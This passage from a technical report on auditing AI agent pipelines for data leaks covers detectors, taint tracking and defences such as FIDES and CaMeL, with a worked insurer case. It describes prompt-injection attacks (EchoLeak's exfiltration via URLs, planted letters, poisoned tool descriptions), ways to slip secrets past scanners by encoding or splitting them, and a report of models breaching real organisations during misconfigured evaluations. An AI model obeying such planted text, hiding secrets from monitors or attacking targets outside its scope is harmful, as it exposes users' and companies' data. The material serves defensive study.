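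Judges agree well with people when the question is clear. *MuPPET* (2026) found agreement of 94% to 96% on 103 samples. Guo and colleagues report that the judge for their office tasks agreed with human reviewers on 92% of 50 tasks. They attribute this to written rules about what each task may disclose and to requiring the judge to cite the leaked text.

The next table gives precision and recall from three sets of tests. Zafar and Nowaczyk used invented messages, *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) used tutoring sessions full of numbers, and El Yagoubi and colleagues used 1,000 labelled segments of agent traces.

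| Detector | Text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy | Clean messages | 67.8% | 85.3% |
| spaCy | Messy messages | 67.6% | 70.6% |
| Presidio | Clean messages | 75.5% | 89.3% |
| Presidio | Messy messages | 74.4% | 78.0% |
| Small language model (Qwen2.5-3B) | Clean messages | 92.5% | 91.7% |
| Small language model (Qwen2.5-3B) | Messy messages | 92.0% | 78.7% |
| Presidio | Maths tutoring | 25.4% | 74.7% |
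| Search for planted markers | Agent traces | 100% | 8.0% |
| Markers, patterns and NER | Agent traces | 98.9% | 18.0% |
| Language model as judge | Agent traces | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| All of these together | Agent traces | 95.2% | 93.4% |

Pattern matching and NER missed more than 80% of leaks in the agent traces, which are the closest to what a reviewer reads. Most of the leaks El Yagoubi and colleagues detected had been reworded, so the text no longer contained the original value.

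Scores from different tests are hard to compare, partly because the tests define personal data differently. One widely used collection labels "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as containing a passport number, though the sentence doesn't mention a passport. Hsu and Berlin, who work at Cisco, used a language model to relabel that collection under stricter written definitions. Their own detector's recall for social security numbers rose from 23.7% with the old labels to 92.3% with the new ones, with no change in its output. Two other language models chose the new labels in about 70% of the disputed cases they checked, so the new labels are probably better but far from certain.

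### From a match to a finding

A match shows only that a value is present. The same policy number may be appropriate in a database lookup result but not in an email to a third party. To judge whether a match is a leak, a reviewer needs to know where in the trace it occurred, who the user was, whose data it is, and who received the data.

Suppose the insurer searches Ms Adler's trace for policy numbers. In S2, the retrieval step, the search finds one in the repair firm's letter (D2) and one in the damage assessor's report (D3). The search pattern doesn't distinguish them, but the root span records Ms Adler as the user, and the insurer's policy register shows that the number in D2 is hers and the number in D3 is another customer's. The match in D2 needs no action, but the match in D3 is a finding because the retriever fetched another customer's file for her request.

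The position of the span also shows how far the data had gone. S2 is a search inside the company, so nobody outside had received D3 at that point. The next step, S3, sent it to a router and then to a provider the insurer had not chosen.

| Match | Span | Recipient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Adler's number, in D2 | S2 | Assistant handling her claim | Proper |
| Stranger's number, in D3 | S2 | Assistant handling Ms Adler's claim | Finding: wrong customer's file |
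| Stranger's number, in the prompt | S3 | Router and inference provider | Finding: data left the company |
| Ms Adler's number, in the claim record | S4 | Assistant handling her claim | Proper |
| Ms Adler's number, in the email | S6 | Ms Adler | Proper |
| The same number, in the copied email | S6 | Second address | Finding: unapproved recipient |

In El Yagoubi and colleagues' benchmark, the list of permitted fields can differ by channel, so a field that one agent is allowed to pass to another may still be forbidden in a log or a saved file. An operator can write similar lists for its tools and use a program to check each match against them.

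Some permissions depend on the purpose of the request, which a list can't always capture. *CAPID* (2026) trains a small model to judge whether each piece of personal data is relevant to the user's question. Training raised its accuracy from 51% to 93%. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026), a judge received the task, the recipient, the purpose and the permitted scope, and could delete parts of an agent's answer. It did not need to see the protected values. Average task completion on 84 tasks with privacy limits rose from 21.4% to 54.8%, because the edited answers no longer broke those limits.

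### Why most alerts are false when leaks are rare

Suppose an operator scans 1,000,000 spans, of which 1,000 contain a leak, using a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The detector flags 950 of the leaks and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless spans. Only 950 of the 10,940 alerts are real, a precision of about 8.7%. At two minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take about 365 hours.

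In general, if r is the recall, f the false-positive rate and b the share of spans that contain a leak,

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

When b is small, better recall hardly improves precision. Perfect recall would raise precision from 8.7% to only 9.1%, whereas lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 49%.

Precision depends on how common leaks are, so the 95.2% precision in El Yagoubi and colleagues' test does not carry over to ordinary traffic. Their figures imply that about half of the test segments contained a leak. If one span in a thousand contained one, the same recall and 4.8% false-positive rate would give a precision of 1.9%.

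Hsu and Berlin set their thresholds so that the search for each kind of data raised false alerts on at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. An operator that searches for all twelve kinds could therefore still see false alerts on up to 1.2% of conversations.

Context rules can remove many of the remaining errors. For example, the insurer could drop every match in which the data belongs to the user and stays inside the company. Suppose such rules remove 90% of the false alerts and mistakenly remove 50 true ones. Suppose also that a judge then reads the remaining alerts, with the same 92.6% recall and 6.2% false-positive rate that El Yagoubi and colleagues measured for their judge.

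| Stage | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Share of all leaks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 95.0% |
| After context rules | 900 | 999 | 47.4% | 90.0% |
| After the judge | 833 | 62 | 93.1% | 83.3% |

The judge processes 1,899 spans instead of a million, so an expensive model is affordable. But the final precision estimate is optimistic, because the false alerts that reach the judge are the ones that most resemble leaks. If the judge wrongly accepted 30% of them, precision would be about 74%.

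*Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) tested two-stage checking on code. Pattern matching collected candidate secrets, then a small trained model separated the real ones from false matches, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.985. Half of the 3,000 candidates were real secrets, so the score would be lower where real secrets are rarer.

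A second stage cannot recover a leak that the first stage missed. The 95% recall in the example is realistic for email addresses, but patterns and NER found only 18% of the leaks in El Yagoubi and colleagues' agent traces. At that rate, 820 of the 1,000 leaks would never reach the judge. An operator worried about reworded data should therefore send the judge every span that sends text to an outside party, whether or not a pattern matched, even though this costs more.

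### PRISM and secrets that spread between agents

Detectors that scan finished text can raise an alert only after the model has written the secret. By then, other agents may have read it. Tapwal and colleagues study pipelines in which several agents add their output to one shared text. If one agent puts a password there, each later agent may repeat it. If three later agents each have an independent 20% chance of repeating it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

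PRISM monitors a model while it writes. Before choosing each token (a word or part of a word), the model gives every possible token a probability. In ordinary prose, several tokens are usually plausible, but when the model copies a key from its prompt, one token is nearly certain at each step, so the entropy of the probabilities falls. This entropy is calculated with the same formula the scanners above use, but over the model's next-token probabilities instead of the characters in a string.

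At each step, PRISM combines 16 signals, including entropy, credential-like text and recent tool use, into a risk score between 0 and 1. It lets the token pass if the score is below 0.30, masks it from 0.30 up to 0.60, and stops the output at 0.60 or above. The signal with the most weight is an ordinary pattern for identifiers, so low entropy is less decisive than the theory might suggest.

Tapwal and colleagues trained the score on 195 tasks with invented healthcare credentials. They then tested it on 2,000 tasks set in an invented payments company with 40 secrets. The tasks covered 13 categories of attack, such as prompt injection and impersonating someone in authority, at three levels of pressure. Four small open models acted as planner, researcher, coder and executor.

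| Defence | Tasks that leaked a secret | Reported recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | – |
| Presidio | 65.8% | 5.4% |
| TruffleHog | 64.2% | 7.0% |
| detect-secrets (entropy scanner) | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Trained classifier | 19.2% | 52.0% |
| Trained span tagger | 15.0% | 56.2% |
| PRISM | 0.0% | 71.2% |

Some of these comparisons are weak. Presidio is mainly a tool for personal data, and the baselines ran with default settings. The paper also lists a language-model judge, but its results are identical to a simple rule-based filter's in every column, which suggests a mistake.

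PRISM's figures are hard to reconcile. The paper puts 67.9% of outputs in the zone where PRISM stops the model, yet reports that PRISM modified only 10.7%. One appendix defines recall as the share of leaking tasks in which live monitoring reacted, with fingerprint matching as a fallback. By that definition, monitoring missed 28.8% of the leaking tasks, but the paper reports that removing the fallback left the leak rate at zero. Precision is 100% on the full benchmark and 86.4% on a 200-task subset. The drop in entropy is a plausible warning sign, but the claim of zero leaks needs independent replication.

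Even if the figures are correct, PRISM would help few reviewers directly. It needs the model's token probabilities, which commercial providers may not supply and which the standard trace fields do not include. When it used only text signals, 1.4% of tasks in a subset of 200 still leaked. It also detects only credentials. Tapwal and colleagues did not test it against attackers who deliberately disturb the probabilities.

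### What text detectors miss

Paraphrase is the most common problem. D3 might describe "the baker on Mill Lane whose cellar flooded in May", which, in a small town, identifies a customer without giving a name or number. In *REDACT* (2026), Presidio found 2% of partial mentions of personal data and 7% of disguised ones. For the most sensitive kinds of data, Presidio's recall was 7%, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

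Translation also lowers recall. It leaves a policy number unchanged but changes the words that identify it as one. Hsu and Berlin's detector found every example of card, social security and tax numbers in English, but about 65% in Hindi and Telugu. El Yagoubi and colleagues calibrated their judge only on English, so an operator with customers who use other languages would have to test it again.

Encoding a value defeats most detection patterns, and even small layout changes can. In Tapwal and colleagues' tests, adding a space after every fourth character cut detect-secrets' detection rate from 98.6% to 4.1%. Writing the secret in hexadecimal cut TruffleHog's rate from 67.6% to 4.1%. Operators can remove spaces, decode common formats and scan the text again, but an attacker can choose an encoding they did not anticipate.

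An agent can also split a secret across spans, with half of a key in one tool call and half in the next. A pattern for the whole key matches neither half. Joining the text of neighbouring spans before scanning helps if the halves end up next to each other. Fingerprinting eight-character runs is more reliable, because each half of a 40-character key contains 13 such runs.

Some confidential material has no set format, such as a plan to buy a competitor or the reason an insurer rejected a claim. Trained detectors usually have a fixed list of categories. OpenAI's Privacy Filter has eight categories, and OpenAI does not present it as a guarantee of compliance (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, 2026). Fingerprints work if the operator has the document and the model copies from it word for word. A judge can look for the subject, but only if someone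 has written down that it is confidential.

In other cases, no single piece of text is sensitive on its own. In the weather example from *ToolMinimize*, the cancer hospital's address contains no diagnosis, but the weather company could infer one from it. A judge might make the same inference if instructed to. When the wording has changed completely, the operator has to track the data from its source document to the step where it left the pipeline, instead of searching for it in the text.

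## Following data from its source to where it ends up

To follow data through a pipeline, a reviewer starts at the source, the step that brought the data in, and looks for every sink, a step through which the data could have left or taken effect. Security engineers call this taint tracking. They label data at its source and follow the label to the sinks it reaches. A label can mean that the data is confidential and should not reach outsiders, or that outsiders wrote it and it should not decide what the agent does. The repair firm's letter in Ms Adler's case needs both labels.

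### Why labels spread too far

In ordinary software, a taint tracker labels values and follows them through the program's instructions. If the program copies a phone number from one variable to another, the tracker copies the label too. TaintDroid, an early tracker for Android phones, monitored private data this way. The method works because each instruction has known inputs and a known result. The program's decisions are also visible in the code as branches, such as "if the balance is below zero, send a warning".

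A model call gives the tracker much less information. The whole prompt goes in and a block of text comes out, and the model may have copied, summarised, translated or ignored any sentence in the prompt. A document can also affect which tool the agent calls without any of its words appearing in the call. That choice happens inside the model, and the trace doesn't record it.

The cautious solution is to assume that everything in the prompt influenced everything in the answer. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write this as a rule for combining labels. If a model reads x and y and writes z, then

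label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

where ⊔ means the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. Trusted and untrusted text together give untrusted text. If a label lists the people who may read something, the combined label keeps only the people on both lists.

Suppose anyone may read the policy terms (D1), Ms Adler and the claims staff may read the repair firm's letter (D2), and another customer and the claims staff may read the damage assessor's report (D3). Once all three are in the prompt, only the claims staff may read what the model writes next. A strict system would block the email to Ms Adler, even if it contained nothing from D3. The block would at least expose a real fault, since D3 should never have been in the prompt. But the system would also block the email if the retriever had fetched a harmless staff-only handbook instead of D3.

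Costa and colleagues tested these labels and tool-call checks on a GPT-4o agent in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Even with no attacks in the test, the share of banking tasks the agent completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%, and the share of Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20%. An operator that used the rule to raise alerts instead of blocking calls would get an alert for nearly every email its assistant sent after reading an outside document.

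Costa and colleagues also describe a less strict approach from earlier research. It looks for a smaller set of messages from which the model can write a comparable answer, has the model write the answer again from those messages alone, and applies only their labels to the new answer.

### How NeuroTaint reconstructs a flow

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a system that looks for evidence of each flow after a run finishes. The operator first lists which tools count as sources, such as a web search, and which count as sinks, such as sending an email.

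NeuroTaint builds a provenance graph, which links each piece of data and each action in a run to what it came from. Each tool call is a node with its arguments, session and labels. Each link has a label, the kind of evidence for the link and a confidence score, none of which are included in the parent links of an ordinary trace.

When the run reaches a sink, NeuroTaint collects the sources that could have reached it and compares their text with the sink's arguments. It tries four checks, starting with the one that takes the least compute.

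| Check | What NeuroTaint compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planted marker | A unique code added to the source text, and the sink's arguments | Somebody has to add the code before the model reads the text |
| Shared wording | The longest sequence the two texts have in common, as a share of the shorter text | Misses complete rewording |
| Similar meaning | Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning | Misses a short passage in a long document |
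| Similar meaning in pieces | The embedding of each part of the source, and that of the sink's arguments | Can match text that is merely on the same subject |

For the last two, NeuroTaint calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The threshold is usually 0.60, but it is 0.85 for text from retrieval or memory.

If all four checks fail, NeuroTaint tests whether the source affected the decision to act. It replaces the source's text with something neutral, such as "No relevant information found", and gives a language model both versions of the history. The model predicts whether the agent would still make the same call with the same arguments. If it predicts a change, NeuroTaint reports an influence. This takes less compute than running the agent again, but the result is one model's prediction of what another would do,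 and the confidence score is the predicting model's own estimate.

The test also removes sources one at a time. If two emails contain the same instruction and either alone would have been enough, removing one changes nothing, so the test could wrongly rule out both.

To follow data through memory, NeuroTaint stores the labels beside the saved text and restores them when an agent reads that text again. It also saves the whole graph at the end of each session. It runs the same checks when the agent reaches a sink, so reading saved text does not raise an alert by itself.

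Cai and colleagues divide flows into three classes:

- Explicit content propagation means that the source's content reaches the sink, perhaps in other words. In their example, a web page contains a patient note and a hidden request to include it, reworded, in a research memo. The memo then gives the patient's diagnosis and treatment.
- Implicit control influence means that the source changes what the agent does, although its content does not appear in the sink. An email marked "urgent" might cause an agent to run a tool it would otherwise have left alone.
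- Asynchronous provenance reuse crosses a gap between sessions or passes through stored memory. An agent saves a confidential revenue forecast on one day, and three days later another session puts the figure in a report.

The paper's main example of the second class is less clear than the email marked "urgent". A poisoned search result tells an agent to send its findings to an outside address, and the agent does. Cai and colleagues say this leaves no data at the sink, but the address appears in both the search result and the tool call, so a simple text comparison would have found the match.

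### How much the TaintBench results show

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contain a flow from source to sink. They compared NeuroTaint with a version of FIDES, which Costa and colleagues designed to enforce label rules during a run.

| System | Flows found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
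|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 of 200 | 16 of 200 | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| FIDES baseline | 108 of 200 | 106 of 200 | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 |

The audit added an average of 0.25 seconds per execution unit. Because it happens afterwards, users don't have to wait for it.

The paper is a preprint that introduces both the detector and the benchmark, and both are built around the same three classes of flow. On two older public benchmarks, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, NeuroTaint and the FIDES baseline scored almost the same. Those benchmarks label unsafe actions rather than flows, so their results don't refute the large difference on TaintBench, but they don't support it either.

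The comparison also puts FIDES at a disadvantage. Cai and colleagues treated any path from a labelled source to a labelled sink as an alert, whereas FIDES was built to hide untrusted text from the agent and block forbidden calls. Their baseline raised no alerts on four of the 20 frameworks, which looks more like a problem with the set-up than a result. Without those four, its recall would be 67.5%, still well below NeuroTaint's.

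One setting could have made NeuroTaint's false-alarm rate look lower than it is. The paper gives a similarity threshold of 0.95 for "safe-control policies", compared with the usual 0.60. If these are the policies for scenarios without a flow, as the name suggests, NeuroTaint required a closer match before raising an alert in the cases where an alert would be wrong. An operator could not do this without knowing in advance which runs were safe.

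Most of the false alarms came from 14 scenarios in which the agent's output was on the same subject as the source but did not come from it. NeuroTaint flagged all 14. Nearly everything an insurer's assistant reads or writes is about claims, so this kind of error could be common there. Flows would also be much rarer than in TaintBench. If one run in a hundred contained a flow, the reported recall and 8% false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 11%.

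The recall figure is also hard to interpret, because TaintBench's labels describe the flows each scenario should produce. If an agent doesn't behave as planned and a flow never happens, it still counts as one NeuroTaint missed. Recall fell to 0.547 when Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agents instead of GPT-4.1 mini, which Cai and colleagues attribute partly to stronger models refusing to take the harmful step. They also ran every scenario five times and took a majority vote, while a reviewer usually has one trace of the event.

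NeuroTaint needs the full arguments and results of tool calls and the model's intermediate reasoning. OpenTelemetry's default fields include none of this. An operator that stores this data could use NeuroTaint to suggest links for a person to check, but the TaintBench scores are weak evidence of how many of those links would be right.

### Tracing the copied email back to the repair firm's letter

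A reviewer can do much of this by hand for a single incident. In Ms Adler's trace, the email in S6 went to a second address, which also appears in the repair firm's letter. That match alone doesn't prove that the address came from the letter. The insurer may have the firm's address in its claims database, or someone may have put it in the email tool's settings.

The reviewer should look for the following evidence, from S2 to S6:

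1. The retrieved text in S2 contains the address, and the document identifier shows that it came from D2.
2. The prompts in S3 and S5 include that part of D2. If the pipeline cut the letter short before the address, the model could not have read it there.
3. The claim record returned in S4 does not contain the address.
4. The customer's message, the operator's instructions and any notes from memory do not contain it either.
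5. The model's request in S5 already includes the address as a recipient. If it appears only in S6, the tool's own code or settings added it.

The reviewer should also read the text around the address. If the letter contains a request for copies of all correspondence, the model may have treated it as an instruction. If the address is only part of the letterhead, the model probably copied the firm in without being told to. The insurer has to fix the email tool in both cases, but only the request suggests that somebody may have written the letter to influence the assistant.

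To confirm the source, the insurer can replay the request from S3, the first model call that read D2. The replay should use the same model version, instructions, settings and recorded `lookup_claim` result. It should also fix the inference provider, since the router might otherwise choose a different one. A dummy version of `send_email` can record the recipients without sending anything.

| Letter used in the replay | Result if D2 supplied the address | Result if another source did |
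|---|---|---|
| Original letter | Copy to the firm's address | Copy to the firm's address |
| Neutral text in place of the letter | No copy | Copy to the firm's address |
| Letter with a different address | Copy to the new address | Copy to the firm's address |

The changed address gives the strongest evidence, because if it turns up among the recipients, it can only have come from the letter. Removing the letter changes the prompt in many ways at once, and any of them could affect the model's behavior. If the letter contains a request for copies, another replay without that sentence would show whether the request caused the copying.

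The insurer should run each version repeatedly, since the same prompt can produce different tool calls. If the original letter leads to a copy in 30% of runs, the chance of seeing no copies in 20 runs is 0.7^20, or less than 0.1%. If it leads to a copy in 5% of runs, that chance is about 36%, so 20 runs would prove very little.

### EchoLeak

Researchers at the security company Aim Security found a real flow of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions about a company's emails and documents, and published it in June 2025 as EchoLeak. It began with an email from an outsider to an employee that contained text meant for the model. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related topic, the retriever could put that email in the same prompt as confidential company documents. The model could then put data from those documents into a web address in its answer,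 and the employee's browser would contact that address without the employee clicking it.

Microsoft listed the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 and rated it critical. It fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said it had affected no customers.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) classifies attackers by how much access they have to an agent. The weakest can only plant text where the agent might read it, but Kim and colleagues consider such attackers highly realistic. EchoLeak required only this level of access.

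A trace that recorded full text would have shown an outsider's email and internal documents in the same retrieval step, then an answer containing an external URL that included company data. Rerunning the question without the email would have tested whether the email caused that answer. A trace that recorded only metadata would have looked like an ordinary question and answer.

A list of sinks should include more than tools, because in this flow the data left through the answer, when the employee's browser displayed it. The browser's request happened outside the pipeline, so the pipeline's trace would probably have ended just before the data reached the attacker.

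### Blocking forbidden flows while the agent runs

FIDES and CaMeL use labels to stop a forbidden flow before it happens. Costa and colleagues built FIDES at Microsoft. When a tool returns text that would make the prompt's label stricter, FIDES stores the text in a variable and gives the agent's main model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the contents, so an instruction hidden in the text cannot affect its plan.

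Suppose a user asks for three emails to be summarised and the summary sent as a Slack message. The main model gets a variable containing the emails and asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise them. The summary goes into another variable, which the main model passes to the Slack tool. A malicious email could still corrupt the summary, but it could not change the recipient or trigger a call to another tool.

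Some tasks depend on the content of the text, such as creating a calendar entry only if an email contains a meeting request. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, so the answer is unlikely to carry a hidden instruction. The main model can also open a variable and read everything in it, but then the prompt takes on the variable's label, and FIDES may block later calls.

Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against the operator's rules. One rule allows an important action only if untrusted text has not influenced it. Another allows data to be sent only to people who are permitted to read it. For Ms Adler's email, the insurer could require the recipients to come from a trusted source, such as her customer record, while letting the body contain text from elsewhere. FIDES would then block any attempt to copy the email to an address from D2.

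The formal guarantee is called explicit secrecy. If two situations differ only in confidential data and the agent goes through the same steps in both, an outsider who sees only the public results cannot tell them apart. The guarantee doesn't cover what the outsider can learn from the agent's choice of steps. If an assistant orders a surveyor's visit only for claims marked as suspicious, the surveyor learns that a claim is suspicious even if the order doesn't mention it. Response times and message sizes can also reveal information.

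The guarantee depends on the operator's labels and on where FIDES applies the rules. In the published design, FIDES checks tool calls and treats answers to the user as harmless. An operator who wanted to guard against an attack like EchoLeak would have to check answers too, which Costa and colleagues say is possible.

In tests of FIDES, the unprotected agent carried out 152 attacks and FIDES carried out none, counted after the benchmark's scoring errors were corrected. Every field that the benchmark's attacks used had been labeled as untrusted. The result therefore shows that the rules work when the labels are right, but an operator has to label data without knowing where an attack will come from.

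With its rules on and GPT-4o as the model, FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four settings. The ordinary agent completed 42% with the same kind of rules and 84% with none. Switching to OpenAI's o1 raised FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68%, so some failures came from GPT-4o's difficulty with variables, and newer models may reduce these further. Other failures were by design, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid.

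CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is stricter about planning. One model reads only the trusted request and writes the whole plan as a short program (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). A second model, without tools, extracts facts from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks those records against the operator's rules.

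Nikolaou and colleagues give an example close to the insurer's case. An agent plans to read messages in a channel, find Bob's email address in them and send him a message. An attacker who can post in the channel cannot change this plan but can post a false address for Bob. CaMeL can stop the message only if it has a rule against untrusted recipients. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check that can reject the plan before the agent calls any tool.

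CaMeL's planning model writes code for tool results it has not yet seen, so somebody must document each tool's output format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this a modest, one-time job. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as without any defence.

Estimates of how many tasks CaMeL can complete vary widely. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version stopped all 629 attacks in AgentDojo but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its rules on. Both papers present competing systems. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) does too, but it quotes better figures from earlier work, in which CaMeL with o4-mini completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of tasks, depending on the setting,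 and one attack in 963 succeeded. Because the set-ups differ, an operator would have to test CaMeL on the operator's own tasks.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that completion rates make such systems look worse than they are. Many real agents already ask a person to approve important actions, but a system that tracks labels needs to ask only when it cannot show that an action follows the rules. In their AgentDojo tests, basic label tracking reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering the completion rate.

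They also let the user approve a piece of data instead of each action based on it. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can read and approve it once, and the agent can then carry out all ten. A mistaken approval then affects all ten actions, so the user has to read the email carefully.

### Passing on more than the task needs

The rules above can permit a flow that includes more data than the task requires. Suppose a user asks an agent to send an auditor the date and amount of a payment. The agent reads the transaction file and emails the whole record, including the card number and security code. The user chose the recipient and no attacker was involved, so a rule that checks only whether the request was trusted would allow the email.

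Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, call this data over-exposure and define it with sets. Let R be everything the source returned, T what the agent transmitted, I what the user intended to send, and N what the receiving tool needed for the task. The over-exposed data is

(T \ (I ∪ N)) ∩ R

In words, it is everything the agent sent that came from the source and that the user neither intended nor needed to send. In the payment example, R and T are both the whole record and I is the date and amount, so the card number and security code are left over.

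AgentRaft looks for such cases before release. It works out which tools can pass data to which others, finds the routes from sources to sinks, and writes requests that should send the agent down each route. For each request, it labels every field except those the user wants to share. It then records the data at the source, the tools in between and the sink. Three language models vote on whether each extra field was necessary.

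Lin and colleagues found over-exposure on 347 of 608 routes (57%). They tried five requests on each route and counted the route if any of them led to over-exposure. Of the 3,035 requests, 1,158 (38%) did. In those 1,158 requests, the agents sent 2,756 fields, of which 1,803 (65%) were unnecessary. The 65% excludes requests without over-exposure, so it is not the share of unnecessary fields across all requests.

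Lin and colleagues collected 6,675 tools from a public directory but tested only four agents of their own, with a total of 121 functions. They used GPT-5.1 and generated the user data with another model. Commercial agents don't expose the detailed records that AgentRaft needs, so the results show that the problem is easy to produce, but not how common it is in products.

The voting results deserve some caution too. In one of the four settings, each model alone misjudged 21% to 22% of the fields. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would be wrong about 12% of the time, but Lin and colleagues report errors on fewer than 3% of the fields. For an error rate that low, the models would have to make their mistakes on different fields almost every time. The check also covered only requests that AgentRaft had already flagged, so it cannot be used to estimate how many cases the vote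 missed entirely.

AgentRaft's search method is useful even if the exact rates are wrong. In the office setting, 150 requests aimed at particular routes uncovered 93 of 94 known problems, while 150 written without the map of routes uncovered 11. An operator that relies on ordinary customer requests may therefore take a long time to discover a bad combination of tools.

An operator can apply the same definition to stored traces by comparing the fields a source returned with those a sink received. The definition is harder to apply there because real users rarely list exactly what they want to share. It also excludes data from the user's message. In the earlier weather example, the user named the cancer hospital herself, so AgentRaft's formula would not count the hospital's name as over-exposed, although the weather service didn't need it.

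## Finding unsafe configurations by comparing traces with declared settings

The searches described so far start from a piece of data and look for where it went. A reviewer can also start from a setting and look for steps it should have prevented. This sometimes exposes a fault before any data has leaked.

### Turning a setting into a query

The operator writes down the settings the pipeline should have. A reviewer uses that list to work out what the traces should contain, searches for traces that differ, and checks the actual settings to find out why.

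For the router in Ms Adler's case, suppose the insurer allows only two providers to process customers' letters, and only on servers in the European Union. Every model-call span should then include one of those providers and an EU region. The query returns any span with another provider or a region outside the EU, or with either field empty. A search for wrong names alone would miss every request for which the router didn't report a provider.

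A departure can appear even when the router's settings are correct. The insurer may have approved a third provider and forgotten to update the list, or the instrumentation may have inferred the wrong provider name from the request format. Someone has to read the router's settings to find out whether they are wrong.

The insurer should read them even if the query returns nothing. A router that picks the cheapest provider may have chosen an approved one all year while its settings allowed fifty others, and the first departure would come on the day prices changed. (Finding out what a provider does with the letters takes a different kind of test, with planted data.)

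Many operators have no written configuration. They can list the providers, regions, tools, credentials and email recipients in last month's traces, and ask whoever is responsible for each one to approve or reject it. However, people may approve whatever is already there. For example, the second address in S6 could be approved because the assistant had been writing to it for months.

Test environments need such lists too. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. An evaluation usually has a short list of permitted targets, so it is easy to write an alert for connections to any other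 address. The alert should use network records as well as tool spans, because tool spans can miss what a script does.

### Eight faults and their signs in a trace

| Fault | Sign in the traces | Confirming check |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval without a tenant filter | A document's owner is neither the user's tenant nor "shared", or the retrieval span records no filter | Read the search request that the retriever sends, and repeat it from a test account |
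| Shared cache | One stored answer goes to several tenants, often with no model call in the trace | Check that the cache stores answers separately for each tenant |
| Over-broad tool credentials | The same credential serves every customer, or has permissions that no tool call uses | List the credential's permissions in the system that issued it |
| Unexpected provider or region | A provider, address or region is missing from the approved list | Read the routing settings and the provider's own log |
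| Guardrail that never fires | No guardrail decisions, or thousands of approvals and no blocks | Send a harmless input that the guardrail must block |
| Secret in the system prompt | A secret scanner finds the same string in the instructions of every request | Find the string in the prompt template and replace the secret |
| Changed tool description | The description's hash differs from the approved one | Compare the two texts and ask the tool's owner about the change |
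| Disabled logging | Model calls in the application's traces have no match in the provider's log | Read the logging setting in every account and region |

The shared cache is easy to overlook because it saves money and speeds up answers. Some pipelines store each answer and reuse it for similar questions. If the insurer's cache did not separate answers by customer, another customer who asked "Has my claim been approved?" could receive the answer written for Ms Adler. The trace would contain no retrieval and no model call, so a reviewer who checked only those steps would miss the leak.

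A guardrail that records no blocks may have had nothing to block, and its past block rate helps show whether that is plausible. If it used to block one request in a thousand, the chance of no blocks in 5,000 requests at that rate is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%, so the operator should test it. A new guardrail has no past rate to compare against, so the operator should test it at the start.

A model reads tool descriptions before it chooses a tool, and a description can contain instructions. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026), which reports on an Amazon Web Services (AWS) study of decoy servers, describes an unauthorised attempt in August 2026 to load false tool definitions that would have told an agent to send credentials to an outside server. The attempt failed, and AWS found no agent that had used the definitions. An operator can catch a successful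 change by recording a hash of the descriptions the model received on each call and comparing it with a hash of the declared descriptions. Most mismatches will be routine updates, and a person has to read the new text to tell which ones are.

The application's own span may not be enough to reveal an unexpected provider. Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs* reports that Check Point, a security company, found a flaw in the open-source gateway LiteLLM that could let an attacker redirect the gateway's requests to another server and capture the keys sent with them. The application would still have recorded the correct gateway address. To see the other server, the insurer would have needed the gateway's record of outgoing connections or a network log. LiteLLM fixed the flaw in version 1.83.9, but other AI platforms include LiteLLM as a component, so some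 operators may run an old version without knowing it.

### Another customer's report in Ms Adler's trace

To look for the first fault in the table, the insurer compares each document's owner with the customer who made the request. Each of its customers counts as a tenant. The policy terms (D1) have the owner "shared", since every customer may read them. If the trace store holds one row for each retrieved document, the query is short:

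```sql
SELECT trace_id, customer, document, owner
FROM retrieved_documents
WHERE customer IS NULL
   OR owner IS NULL
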